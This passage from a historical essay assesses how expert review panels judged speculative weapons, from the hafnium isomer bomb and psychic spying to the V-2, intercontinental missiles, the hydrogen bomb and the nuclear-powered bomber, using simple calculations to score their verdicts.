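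Zimmerman paid $20,000 for JASON's review, about 1/1,500 of DARPA's two-year budget. Congress acted five years after JASON reported, because of the failed replications and the publicity. Zimmerman therefore gave the review too much credit when he wrote, in a letter that POGO quotes, that it had saved at least tens of millions of dollars.

Even then, the Energy Department paid for another triggering experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Zimmerman proposed also testing ordinary hafnium, without telling the experimenters which sample was in the beam, so that they could not tune their instruments towards the result they wanted. The organisers rejected his suggestions. An official later called the experiment a success, but by 2007 nobody had published the results. Weinberger (2006), in *Superbomb - or Crapshoot?*, reported yet another review panel.

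In 2008 Senate staff requested an assessment of Russian claims that neutrons could trigger isomers to release their energy. The Livermore reviewers concluded that using isomers to store energy was "impractical" (Hartouni 2011, *Role of nuclear physics research in nuclear nonproliferation, stewardship and homeland security*). Hartouni (2008, *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*) also calculated that an isomer triggered by X-rays would release about a tenth of the energy in the X-rays at the rate Collins claimed, and about a millionth at the highest rate the Argonne results allowed.

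Some dissent remains. Hsu, Talbert and Ward (2017), in *The Creation and Destruction of Hf-178m2 Isomer by Neutron Interaction*, wrote that a decade of experiments had produced no solid conclusions, and proposed a new test with neutrons. They also argued that a large enough lump of isomer would sustain a chain reaction however weak the triggering was. That is wrong if electrons absorb most of the gamma rays, since a larger lump has proportionally more electrons. Their neutron test is reasonable, but a positive result would not support the 1999 claim about X-rays.

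Under the scoring rule, JASON was right that the experiment had not demonstrated triggering. The programme stopped before anyone seriously attempted production, so JASON's prediction about it remains unresolved.

### Psychic spying

Between 1972 and 1995, US intelligence agencies and the military spent about $20 million on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant place or a hidden picture by thought alone. In 1984 the Army asked the National Research Council to examine unusual ways of improving soldiers' performance, including psychic ones. The Council's committee read published experiments, visited laboratories and commissioned papers from outside experts. Its 1988 report, *Enhancing Human Performance*, concluded that 130 years of research had given no scientific justification for believing in psychic phenomena.

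Parapsychologists had one fair complaint. The committee had commissioned the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who co-wrote a paper that rated the methods of some telepathy experiments quite highly. Rosenthal said the committee's chairman had asked him to withdraw that part.

The spying programme continued for seven more years. In 1995 the CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit research organisation, to evaluate it. The organisation gave the laboratory evidence to two experts with opposing views, the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman. In a typical experiment, a viewer described a hidden picture and a judge ranked five pictures by how well they fitted the description. The hidden picture would come first one time in five by chance.

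Utts concluded that the effect was real, and that other laboratories had found effects of similar size. Hyman agreed that the scores were too high to be luck, but did not accept that psychic powers explained them. The project's director had judged the recent experiments himself, and Hyman wanted independent judges and replication by other laboratories.

The institute did not have to settle this argument, because it also interviewed the intelligence officers who had received the viewers' reports. The officers had found the reports vague and often wrong, and no report had ever guided an intelligence operation. The CIA closed the programme. Edwin May, the project's director, objected that the reviewers had examined only a small part of its record.

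Nobody has since found a psychic effect that other laboratories can reliably reproduce. One of the most careful attempts was the Transparent Psi Project, published in 2023. Believers and sceptics agreed the rules in advance, and ten laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which people guess which of two curtains on a screen will turn out to hide a picture. The original experiment had reported 53% correct guesses, but the new one, with over 2,000 participants, found just under 50%, as expected by chance. It tested seeing the future rather than remote viewing, so it supports the 1988 verdict only indirectly. That verdict still counts as right, because the committee claimed only that the evidence did not justify belief.

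### Quantum radar

Quantum radar relies on an effect that physicists accept, but its practical advantage for radar is in doubt. The radar would send out microwaves entangled with a second beam kept at the receiver, so measurements of the two would be more closely linked than classical physics allows. Comparing the echo with the stored beam should make a faint echo easier to pick out from noise. Promoters hoped this would expose stealth aircraft, and in 2018 China displayed what The War Zone's *Quantum Radar Offers No Benefits To The Military Say Pentagon Science Advisors* calls an alleged prototype.

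A Defense Science Board task force of 11 people, mostly from companies, universities and research laboratories, assessed the readiness of quantum technologies for the Pentagon. Its public summary, *Applications of Quantum Technologies* (2019), states in one sentence that quantum radar "will not provide upgraded capability to DoD", and gives no reasons. The task force did think that quantum sensors were ready for military use, and that quantum illumination, the technique behind the radar, might improve some kinds of imaging.

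The physics suggests what they were. Theorists had calculated in 2008 that entanglement could at best match the performance of a conventional radar with four times the power. The advantage also appears only when the signal is extremely weak, with less than about one photon in each separate slot of time and frequency. For a 10-gigahertz radar with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz, the limit is

6.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per photon × 10⁹ slots per second ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts

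Air-defence radars transmit kilowatts. An engineer can match the quantum advantage by building a conventional transmitter with four times the power, which is trivial at this level.

Experiments since 2019 have confirmed both the effect and its limits. In 2023 a group at the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon beat the best possible conventional radar of the same signal power by about 20%, but the whole experiment, including the "target", was inside a refrigerator close to absolute zero. No one has publicly shown a quantum radar that detects aircraft better than an ordinary one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still repeats the board's verdict, though it cites no new evidence. The evidence so far favours the verdict, but it isn't settled, because the board set no end date and nobody has published a full-scale test.

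### Why the effects were easier to judge than the engineering

Collins claimed that the effect had already occurred in a laboratory, so another group could test the claim within a few years, without predicting how much money or ingenuity engineers would have in future. The iodine laser was at least 100,000 times too weak for missile defence in 1987. Engineers then made it about 200 times more powerful, but they can't strengthen an effect that doesn't exist.

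Reviewers could also compare the claim with a number predicted by theory. The hafnium result exceeded the prediction a million-fold, which was a strong reason for doubt, though not proof, since theories can be incomplete. The doubt became convincing when a separate group tried to replicate the result at Argonne and found nothing, because Collins's claim implied a definite signal there. In the psychic experiments, no theory predicted how large the effect should be, so Utts and Hyman could look at the same data and disagree.

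The House committee's rule, to demonstrate the effect before planning production, would have saved most of the money DARPA spent. It is a good rule for spending, but reviewers shouldn't always wait for proof of the effect before assessing a weapon. JASON and Herrmannsfeldt strengthened their case by considering what would happen if Collins were right, and the American Institutes for Research judged usefulness while its experts still disagreed about the effect.

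### Why the spending continued

JASON's client was an arms-control official with no authority over DARPA's budget. DARPA had also lost a regular source of contrary advice when it dropped JASON in 2002. It then created a panel and told it to study production, so members who doubted the effect had no formal way to raise their doubts.

Supporters could also appeal to fear of a rival. In a 2002 technology list, the Pentagon warned that the bombing of Hiroshima came less than six years after the first paper on fission. But other laboratories quickly reproduced fission, and none reproduced the hafnium result. *Imaginary Weapons* (Gibbons, 2007) argues that secrecy also helped the project by keeping outside scientists from examining the claims. Staff moved on, too. "No one remembers the failure," DARPA's director, Tony Tether, told Weinberger (*“Imaginary Weapons,” Whole Lotta Fun*, 2006). Tether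 meant this as an advantage, because it let the agency try old ideas again.

That attitude has some merit, since an agency that never revisits rejected ideas will miss the few that later become practical. Weinberger, though a severe critic, thought it was reasonable to explore hafnium at first. She objected that DARPA funded only experimenters who had taken part in the original work and never paid an independent group to repeat it. If DARPA feared that Russia was building a hafnium bomb, an independent replication was the quickest way to find out whether Russia could build one.

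## Which weapons did eminent reviewers wrongly dismiss?

The physicists who rejected the hafnium bomb were right, but other eminent reviewers have dismissed weapons that worked. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines far too heavy for aircraft, less than a year after a jet had flown in Germany. In 1943 Winston Churchill's scientific adviser argued that Germany's long-range rocket was probably a hoax. After the war Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research, advised the public to stop thinking about missiles that could cross an ocean.

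The rocket and turbine reviewers made reasonable calculations about one kind of machine and then rejected every kind. That explanation fits Bush less well, because his main mistake was to assume that atomic bombs would stay scarce.

### The rocket that was too heavy to fly

By the spring of 1943 British intelligence had several reports of a large rocket at Peenemünde, on Germany's Baltic coast. Churchill's government appointed Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to find out whether it was real. The leading sceptics were Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), the Oxford physicist who advised Churchill, and Alwyn Crow, who ran Britain's rocket programme.

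Crow did not think long-range rockets were absurd. In his 1947 lecture, *The Rocket as a Weapon of War in the British Forces*, he said Britain had considered designs with ranges of 500 and 900 miles in about 1936, then dropped them to concentrate on air defence. But his team had chosen cordite, the solid propellant used in guns, because liquid fuel was more complicated and cost more. The main rockets the team produced during the war had motors two to five inches across.

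A cordite rocket burns its fuel inside its own body, so the whole casing has to withstand the pressure of the gas:

wall thickness = pressure × radius ÷ stress the steel can safely bear

Aerial photographs suggested that the German rocket was about 2 metres across, which gives a radius of 1 metre. If the gas is at 60 bar and the steel can safely bear 1,200 bar, the wall must be 60 × 1 ÷ 1,200 = 0.05 metres thick, or about two inches. An eight-metre tube with walls that thick would weigh about 20 tonnes. A reconstruction of the argument on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare has the same casing and puts the loaded rocket at about 40 tonnes.

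How far could it fly? Ignoring gravity and air resistance,

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full weight ÷ empty weight)

With an exhaust speed of about 2 km/s and half its weight in fuel, the cordite rocket gains 2 × ln(40 ÷ 20), or 1.4 km/s. The real rocket, the V-2, weighed nearly 13 tons, of which 9 were fuel and liquid oxygen. At a similar exhaust speed, it gains 2 × ln(13 ÷ 4), or about 2.4 km/s. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so the cordite rocket would fly about a third of the V-2's 200 miles, or about 70 miles. It would not reach London from Calais, which is more than 90 miles away.

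The sceptics were therefore right about a single-stage cordite rocket. They thought a cordite rocket would need perhaps four stages and weigh up to 100 tonnes to reach London, according to *Wartime Prelude*, a chapter from a history of the Anglo-Australian missile project. Cherwell then reasoned that a rocket this large would need a huge gun or ramp to launch it. Nobody had found such a launcher, so he concluded that the rocket did not exist, according to another Weapons and Warfare article.

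This argument did not apply to the V-2, which burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Pumps forced the liquids into a small combustion chamber, the only major part that had to withstand the pressure of the burning gas, so the rest of the rocket could be light. Even people who took the threat seriously missed this. In his report of 26 August 1943 on *German long-range rocket development*, Sandys accepted that a range of 200 miles was possible if the Germans had "a new fuel with a very high calorific value". The Germans had no such fuel and had saved weight mostly by using less steel.

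### What the intelligence showed

R. V. Jones, a physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, started from evidence of what the Germans were doing. His section's *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943) drew on agents, prisoners and photographs, and concluded that the rocket was real "beyond doubt of 'planting'". It also correctly noted that the Germans were having trouble controlling the rocket in flight.

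But Jones was badly wrong about its weight. Basil Collier's official history of Britain's wartime defences (1957) has the best account of the estimates, mainly in the chapter *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*.

| Estimate | Length | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army paper, April 1943 | 95 feet | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| Sandys, May 1943 | 20 feet | 70 tons | Up to 10 tons |
| Jones, 26 June 1943 | 38 feet | 40–80 tons | No figure |
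| Sandys, 28 June 1943 | 38 feet | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons of explosive |
| Jones, August 1944 | No figure | About 12 tons | About 1 ton |
| The V-2 as built | 46 feet | Nearly 13 tons | Just under 1 ton |

The first of the 1943 estimates was the closest on weight, apparently by luck. Once photographs had shown how wide the rocket was, the experts assumed it was full of cordite and steel, so their weight estimate got worse even though they had better evidence about its size. The error strengthened the sceptics' doubts, but it also alarmed ministers. Officials calculated that one ten-ton warhead an hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 people in London.

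Ministers heard both sides on 29 June. Cherwell argued that the Germans would not put so much effort into something so unwieldy, and that they had left the "rockets" uncovered at Peenemünde so that British aircraft would photograph them. He suspected the rockets were a hoax to hide some other weapon, possibly a flying bomb. Sandys replied that nobody would stage a hoax likely to get one of Germany's most valuable research stations bombed. Jones agreed with Sandys. The ministers decided to bomb Peenemünde, and nearly 600 aircraft did so in August.

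The missing idea, liquid fuel, was already in Britain. Isaac Lubbock, an engineer working for Shell, had built an engine that burned aviation fuel in liquid oxygen, and Crow had watched it run. According to Weapons and Warfare, Crow did not tell Sandys's group, which learned of the engine only in late September. Lubbock had just returned from the United States, where he saw how pumps could replace the heavy bottles of compressed air that British designers had used to push the fuel. Within days he sketched a liquid-fuel rocket about the size of the one in the photographs. Every member of an eleven-person committee except Crow then agreed that it could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles.

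Cherwell still predicted in October that the rocket would prove to be "a mare's nest". The experts were still discussing a rocket of 60 to 70 tons in November, although some popular accounts say they worked out the correct weight at a meeting in October. They also insisted that the rocket needed a mortar or an extra stage to get off the ground, so intelligence staff wasted time looking for mortars. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of Collier's history, dates the correct weight to August 1944. By then Jones had evidence from a test rocket that had crashed in Sweden, the Polish resistance and captured documents, and had worked out that the rocket used liquid oxygen. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September and killed three people.

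Cherwell was wrong to dismiss the V-2 rocket on engineering grounds, but he was right to suspect a flying bomb. The Germans were developing both, and Walker (1967), in a review of *The Mare's Nest*, judged the flying bomb the more serious threat to Britain. Cherwell also had reason to doubt that a sensible government would build the rocket. V-2s killed more than 2,700 people in Britain, but each one was an expensive and inaccurate way to deliver a ton of explosive. Walker thought the programme took resources that could have produced jet fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Cherwell's mistake was to treat the rocket's poor value as evidence that the Germans were not building it.

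In the 1947 lecture, Crow gave a more favorable account of the reviewers, crediting British work on liquid fuels with helping to assess the German weapons. That work did eventually help, but despite his dissent.

### Vannevar Bush and the 3,000-mile rocket

Vannevar Bush ran the American wartime research programme, and Wiesner (1979) wrote in the memoir *Vannevar Bush* that no American had influenced the growth of science and technology more. In December 1945 a Senate committee asked Bush about the future of atomic weapons. He said that nobody knew how to send an atomic bomb 3,000 miles by rocket and hit a chosen city. He was confident that nobody would do so for "a very long period of time", and wanted the public to leave the idea out of its thinking.

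Bush gave the senators no calculation, but the V-2's figures show why the idea looked hopeless. A missile needs a speed of about 5.8 km/s to travel 3,000 miles, and the V-2 reached 1.5 km/s. Gravity and air resistance take away about another 1 km/s in each case, so the missile's engines must supply 6.8 km/s, while the V-2's supplied 2.4. Three V-2 stages would be just enough. The V-2 weighed 13 tons for each ton it carried, so a three-stage rocket built to the same proportions would weigh 13 × 13 × 13, or about 2,200 tons, for each ton of warhead. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 4.6 tons, so the missile to carry it would weigh about 10,000 tons, as much as a cruiser.

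Accuracy looked just as bad. In the first ten days of the attack on Britain, 27 V-2s arrived and six to eight others failed on the way. Only 16 landed in the London civil defence region, which stretched roughly 15 miles from the centre, so about half missed by more than 15 miles from a range of about 200 miles. If errors grew in proportion to distance, half the missiles fired from 3,000 miles away would miss by more than 200 miles.

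Bush returned to the subject in *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949). He argued that intercontinental rockets would cost far too much to use for carrying ordinary explosives, and that atomic bombs were too scarce and expensive to put on a complicated rocket that might fail or miss.

Several of these premises changed within a decade. Engineers built lighter propellant tanks and more efficient engines. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and designers soon made such bombs much smaller. The first Atlas missiles to enter service, in 1959, carried a warhead that weighed about three-quarters of a ton and had nearly 70 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the new warhead could miss its target by about four times as far as the Nagasaki bomb and do the same damage.

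That made guidance easier, though still demanding. For a missile with a range of 5,500 nautical miles and a speed of about 23,000 feet per second, a speed error of one foot per second moves the point of impact by about a mile. In 1954, after a panel backed the missile, the US Air Force relaxed its accuracy requirement from 1,500 feet to a few miles. Meanwhile, bomb factories had made warheads plentiful, which removed Bush's objection to risking them on a rocket.

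Lighter warheads were not essential, however. The Soviet R-7, which first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, weighed about 280 tonnes and could carry more than 5 tonnes. That is roughly 50 tonnes of missile per tonne of payload, compared with 2,200 for the stack of V-2s. The R-7's designers expected to have a hydrogen bomb, but they built the missile without waiting for a lighter one.

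Bush was right in 1945 that nobody then knew how to build the weapon. His forecast can't be settled under the scoring rule, because twelve years might or might not be "a very long period of time". His advice to stop thinking about the missile was poor either way, since a project that takes ten years has to start well before it looks easy. The 1949 verdict was a wrong dismissal of the missile's usefulness, since by 1967 the United States alone had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

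Some of Bush's contemporaries were more hopeful. The aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán included an illustration of a 6,000-mile rocket in *Where We Stand*, his 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces. *The Other End of a Trajectory* (Hall, 2019) finds that British planners at the end of the war expected long-range missiles to become the best way to deliver atomic bombs. But the Army Air Forces cancelled their intercontinental missile project in 1947, and by 1948 Britain had given up its long-range rocket in favour of jet bombers. Bombers were the only practical choice for most of the next ten years. The R-7 itself took hours to prepare for launch, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful. A government that followed Bush's advice for a year or two would have lost little.

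### The committee that was asked about ships

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas drives a turbine that runs the compressor. The remaining energy can turn a shaft or leave the engine as a jet. In 1938 a US Navy engineer wrote such an enthusiastic account of Swiss turbines for locomotives and power stations that the Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences whether gas turbines could power ships. The Academy's committee included von Kármán, the physicist Robert Millikan and Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors.

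After almost two years' study, the committee recommended that the Navy start a gas-turbine programme. It was right, although success took decades. Most of the US Navy's destroyers now run on gas turbines adapted from an airliner engine.

The embarrassing part of the June 1940 report is a short passage about aircraft. The committee thought a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, even at the higher temperatures engineers hoped to reach soon, compared with about 1.1 pounds for an aircraft piston engine. It considered that gap impossible to close with existing materials.

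Those figures were plausible for the machines it knew. In 1939 the Swiss firm Brown Boveri tested a turbine for a power station at Neuchâtel. The turbine produced 15,400 kilowatts, but the compressor used 11,400, leaving 4,000 to generate electricity. The makers had no reason to save weight because the machine would stand on a concrete floor.

Such an estimate can quickly go out of date. Using the same figures, if the turbine produced 5% more power and the compressor needed 5% less, the useful output would rise by a third, from 4,000 to about 5,340 kilowatts, while the machine's weight stayed about the same. Aircraft engineers could also use thin casings, run the engine much faster and accept a short working life.

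A jet changed the comparison again because it needed no propeller or gearbox. Its power also depends on how fast the aircraft is flying:

horsepower = thrust in pounds × speed in miles per hour ÷ 375

The Junkers Jumo 004, which powered Germany's Me 262 fighter in 1944, weighed about 1,585 pounds and produced about 1,980 pounds of thrust. At 500 miles per hour, that thrust is equivalent to 2,640 horsepower, so the engine weighed 0.6 pounds per horsepower. The committee had put the minimum at more than twenty times that figure. Speed also mattered in an American calculation from 1923, which showed that a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a piston engine and propeller at 250 miles per hour, but that the disadvantage shrank as aircraft flew faster.

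The Academy's committee was wrong about the engineering when it rejected gas turbines for aeroplanes in general. It was wrong even about those that turn propellers. By the early 1950s Rolls-Royce's Dart, a turbine that drove an airliner's propellers, weighed less than 1 pound per horsepower. The popular story that the Academy ruled out the jet is unfair, though, because the Navy had asked about ships, and the passage on aircraft compares engines by horsepower without analysing jets.

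The members could not have known that a Heinkel jet had flown in August 1939, or that Frank Whittle had been running a jet engine in Britain since 1937, because both projects were secret. There is also little sign that their few sentences held back American jets. In early 1941 the government's aeronautics committee, which Bush then chaired, set up a group to study jet propulsion, and later that year the United States obtained Whittle's design from Britain. NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (1991) covers these national decisions in a chapter called "Jet Propulsion: Too Little, Too Late".

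### Nerve, imagination and missing information

The best-known explanation for such mistakes comes from *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in which the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two ways of wrongly declaring something impossible. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Clarke's example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for important facts not yet discovered.

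Crow shows the clearest failure of nerve, since he had seen a liquid-fuel engine work. But nobody had told Sandys's group about the engine, though others in Britain knew of it. Clarke's distinction does not cover that kind of ignorance. Jones's diagnosis, which Walker quotes, fits the British experts better. He said people easily assume that anything their own side has not managed must be "impossible or foolish".

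Bush's mistake fits both of Clarke's categories, failure of nerve and failure of imagination. Multistage rockets were an old idea, and it took nerve to believe that one could cross an ocean. But nobody knew how to make a practical hydrogen bomb until 1951, so in 1949 Bush would have needed imagination to foresee a light warhead powerful enough to make up for poor aim. Von Kármán's record is hard to reconcile with any theory that blames an expert's character, because he helped to dismiss aircraft turbines and then, within about five years, took the intercontinental rocket seriously.

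A more serious limit is that Clarke's categories, failures of nerve and failures of imagination, cover only people who wrongly dismissed a technology. Neither describes Canavan and Teller's proposal for Brilliant Pebbles or Collins's claims about hafnium. Clarke himself had plenty of nerve and imagination, but Airminded's *Arthur C. Clarke and the future of warfare* (2007) checked his 1946 predictions about how rockets would change weapons and found more misses than hits. He foresaw space stations, but he also predicted rocket mines and a return to fighters with gun turrets. A reviewer in 1943 could not have used Clarke's categories to tell whether a particular doubt was correct or came from a lack of nerve.

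A more useful question is how many designs a calculation covers. Herrmannsfeldt's objection to the hafnium bomb could rule out a whole class of weapons. It compared the energy going in with the energy coming out, so it applied to any device that triggered the isomer with X-rays in the way Collins described, unless a chain reaction was possible. The argument from the thickness of a steel casing was also sound, but it applied only to rockets that burn their fuel inside the casing.

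The Germans had once judged rocket fuels much as Crow did. In January 1932 Karl Becker, who oversaw the German army's rocket research, reported that black powder was "the only practical propellant at the moment". He was right, because every liquid-fuel engine so far had failed as a weapon. Becker still let Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the experiments, carry on with a handful of technicians. Two of their liquid-fuel rockets climbed nearly a mile and a half in 1934, and the V-2 made its first fully successful flight in October 1942.

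Most dismissals never become famous because no later event proves them wrong. A few years before the First World War, German arms manufacturers tested a rotating rocket by the Swedish officer Wilhelm Unge. It flew about 4,000 yards but was about a third as accurate as a light howitzer at the same range. The manufacturers rejected it and kept their mortars, which was the right decision for that war.

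## Which ambitious weapons did reviewers endorse, and were they right?

Experts correctly judged early on that some weapons that sounded as far-fetched as the intercontinental rocket could be built, though they were often wrong about the details. A British committee endorsed the atomic bomb in 1941. American advisers gave the hydrogen bomb good odds of working in 1949 while urging the government not to build it, and a panel under the mathematician John von Neumann backed long-range missiles in 1954. The nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States abandoned in 1961, is the best-known failure, but the experts who reviewed it in 1948 were more careful than the Air Force supporters who quoted them.

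### The uranium bomb

In 1940 the British government asked a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, whether anyone could make a bomb from uranium. By their own account they started with "more skepticism than belief", but the MAUD Committee's report (1941) concluded that the bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war.

The bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. A piece of it explodes once it exceeds a certain critical mass, so the committee proposed a gun that would fire two smaller pieces together. The Hiroshima bomb worked that way.

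| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in a bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) | About 51 kg, in 64 kg of enriched uranium |
| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons |
| Weight | Gun of no more than 1 ton | Whole bomb of about 4.4 tons |
| Separation plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | About $500 million for the plant using the method MAUD chose |
| Material for the first bomb | End of 1943 | July 1945 |

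The critical mass depends on how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, which nobody could measure accurately until someone had separated a useful quantity of it. The physicists admitted this uncertainty but thought it very unlikely to change their general conclusion. They were right, even though the Hiroshima bomb used more than four times as much uranium-235 as they expected. Each kilogram also released more energy than they expected, equivalent to about 290 tons of TNT compared with the 160 implied by their figures.

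An American panel under the physicist Arthur Compton was vaguer at first. *Report of the Uranium Committee* listed several military uses of uranium and suggested that the quickest might be to scatter radioactive material from aircraft, though not before 1943. According to the official history published by OSTI, after the MAUD report reached Washington, Vannevar Bush asked Compton for specific figures for critical mass and destructive power, partly to check the British results. The Americans then estimated the destructive power at about 300 tons of TNT per kilogram, very close to the true figure.

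The British date was 19 months too early. The committee had warned that any delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount, and President Roosevelt did not approve the full-scale plants until December 1942. The first bomb's uranium was ready 31 months later, and MAUD had allowed 29 months from its report. But that comparison is generous to the committee, because research continued between the report and the approval, and the Americans spent far more than the committee had imagined.

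The committee also underrated nuclear reactors. It thought heavy water, which some reactors use, was useful only for processes with little immediate value in the war. American reactors that used graphite instead of heavy water made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Under the scoring rule, MAUD's verdict was right about the engineering but counts as a wrong endorsement on timing. Historians still dispute how much the atomic bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, so the claim that they would be decisive remains unresolved.

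### A hydrogen bomb its reviewers opposed

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. In the Super, an atomic bomb would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Eight members, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met for two days at the end of October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort.

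Six members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) signed a statement that the hydrogen bomb "should never be produced" because it might become a weapon of genocide. Two other members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Yet the committee wrote in the technical part of its report that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

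People who wanted the hydrogen bomb gave similar odds. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, put the chance of success above 50-50 while urging Truman to go ahead. A memorandum from the same autumn, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, also gave better than even odds and said the work would probably take at least three years. These matching estimates are good evidence against critics' later accusation that Oppenheimer's committee exaggerated the bomb's difficulty in order to stop it. The committee did emphasise the doubts, and its six-member majority added that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the bomb at all, but that is consistent with odds only a little better than even.

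The committee was careful not to claim more than anyone could know. It could find no experiment short of a full test that would show whether a given design worked, and it thought many tests might be necessary. It also refused to estimate the cost. A supporter, in a letter published by the U.S. State Department, estimated that development would cost $200–300 million, less than a sixth of what the wartime bomb project had cost.

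Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950. That August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible. Calculations that year suggested that the design the committee had discussed would fail because the deuterium would lose heat too fast to keep burning. In early 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a better design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate store of fuel before it ignites.

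The United States tested this design on 1 November 1952, three years after the committee met. The explosion was equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb. The committee had expected "some hundreds of times" the power of existing bombs. The device weighed more than 70 tons and needed refrigeration, so it wasn't a usable weapon. The first American hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry were ready in 1954, still within the five years.

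The verdict was right on engineering and timing, although one success is weak evidence that the odds were "better than even". It was right partly because it did not depend on one design. If a panel had been asked only whether the 1949 design would work, it should have said no. Readers might have taken that answer to apply to all hydrogen bombs, much as Cherwell's sound objection to cordite became an objection to all rockets.

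### Lighter warheads and the Atlas missile

The hydrogen bomb changed the prospects for long-range missiles, which Bush and others had doubted. In 1951 the Air Force asked the aircraft company Convair to study a missile, later called Atlas, that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles. Half the missiles had to land within 1,500 feet of the target, according to Neufeld's official Air Force history (1990).

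In 1953 Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official responsible for research, assembled a group of scientists under von Neumann to review the strategic missiles. FORCE's *Against All Odds* describes how they examined what lighter hydrogen bombs would mean for the missiles. Gardner asked them to predict how much a warhead of a given power would weigh in six or seven years. In February 1954 they answered that hydrogen warheads would soon be light enough for a missile of reasonable size.

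Cutting the warhead from 8,000 pounds to about 3,000 let the planned Atlas shrink from about 440,000 pounds to about 250,000, and from five engines to three. The missile also no longer had to hit what Time's *Missiles Away* called a one-mile "pickle barrel".

More powerful warheads don't account for the whole change in accuracy, however. Suppose a one-megaton hydrogen warhead replaces a 50-kiloton atomic one. The yield is 20 times larger, but by the cube-root rule for blast damage the permitted miss grows far less:

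20^(1/3) ≈ 2.7, and 2.7 × 1,500 feet ≈ 4,100 feet

The panel recommended allowing misses of two or three nautical miles (12,000 to 18,000 feet). It justified the rest of the relaxation by recognising that the Air Force had asked for more accuracy than it needed to destroy a city. Reviewers can sometimes make a weapon feasible by questioning the requirement.

When the panel reported, its forecast of warhead weight was still only a calculation. The 1952 test had shown that the principle worked, but with a device far too heavy for any missile. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a bomb that weighed less than 11 tons and released 15 megatons, or about 1.4 megatons per ton. The missile's warhead needed only about 0.7 megatons per ton. The test made the forecast much more credible, though it did not prove that the warhead would work, because small bombs are harder to make efficient than large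 ones. The Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority on 14 May.

The panel's timetable is usually given as six to eight years, which meant a working missile between 1960 and 1962. The first Atlas missiles went on alert in California in the autumn of 1959. These were few and unreliable, but larger numbers followed within the predicted period. The panel was right about the engineering and the timing. It was also right about the missiles' usefulness, since nobody had a defence against them.

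The programme was harder than Air & Space Forces Magazine later suggested when it claimed that the work had required very little new research and mostly applied existing knowledge. Engineers had to find materials that would protect the warhead from the heat of re-entry, and used special rockets to test them. But they solved the problem, which was among those the panel had expected engineers to handle.

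### The nuclear-powered bomber

A reactor uses so little fuel that a bomber powered by one could in principle stay in the air for weeks. In the simplest design, air passes through the reactor instead of a combustion chamber, gets hot and leaves as a jet. The difficulty is protecting the crew from radiation. In a 1957 talk, now in NASA's archives, the speaker named the shield's weight as the first major disadvantage to overcome.

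Designers could save weight by making the reactor smaller, but then it had to run hotter, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory explained in an early design study. For example, if a spherical reactor inside a shield one metre thick shrinks from a radius of 75 cm to 50 cm, the shield weighs about a third less. But the reactor keeps only 30% of its volume, so each litre has to produce more than three times as much heat.

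In 1947 the Air Force said it could demonstrate nuclear-powered flight in five years. Oppenheimer and other physicists thought this was close to lunacy and wanted to develop heat-resistant materials first. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the question, in a study known as the Lexington Project.

The Lexington group found "a strong probability that some version of nuclear-powered flight can be achieved" if the government supplied enough money and skilled people. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024), the group expected the work to take at least $1 billion and 15 years. *Giving Wings To The Atom* gives $2 billion and 15–20 years. The group also warned that guided missiles might make the bomber obsolete by then, and that a crash would leave the site uninhabitable. It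 recommended a strong programme only if the government decided that the project justified the money, people and nuclear material it would need.

The Air Force quoted the "strong probability", while scientists and budget officials quoted the warning about crashes. The Air Force won the argument, and the government set up the main development programme in 1951.

The programme did have technical successes. At the end of 1955, a reactor at a test site in Idaho ran a jet engine without chemical fuel. But it gave off more gamma radiation than expected, so an aircraft would need a heavier shield. A modified B-36 bomber carried a working reactor on test flights, but the reactor did not power the aircraft.

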